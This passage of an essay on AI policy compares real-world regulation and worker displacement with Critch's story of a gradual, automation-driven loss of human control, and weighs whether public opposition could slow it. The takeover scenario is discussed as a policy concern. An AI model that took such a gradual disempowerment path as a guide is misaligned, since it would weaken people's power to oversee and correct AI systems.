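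Governments have done less about AI than voters might like. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six large companies had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary and concern the safety of AI systems. They do nothing to keep people working in mines, power stations or chip factories. The European Union has binding rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. It said one reason was that technical standards were late, but it also wanted to make European companies more competitive, which resembles the loosening of rules in version 1c of Critch's story.

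Regulators can still act quickly when they see a specific danger, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The companies in Critch's story avoid that reaction because they do nothing obviously harmful until the end. Each step brings cheaper goods, and the people who lose their jobs receive a generous payment. Most real companies that automate jobs treat workers less generously. If companies dismissed millions of people without compensation, they would create an angry opposition long before they could do without human workers, and governments would have much longer to respond than in the story.

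Nobody can predict whether such opposition would succeed. Jedlička accepts that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the system it attacks. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out with little warning, as revolutions often have.
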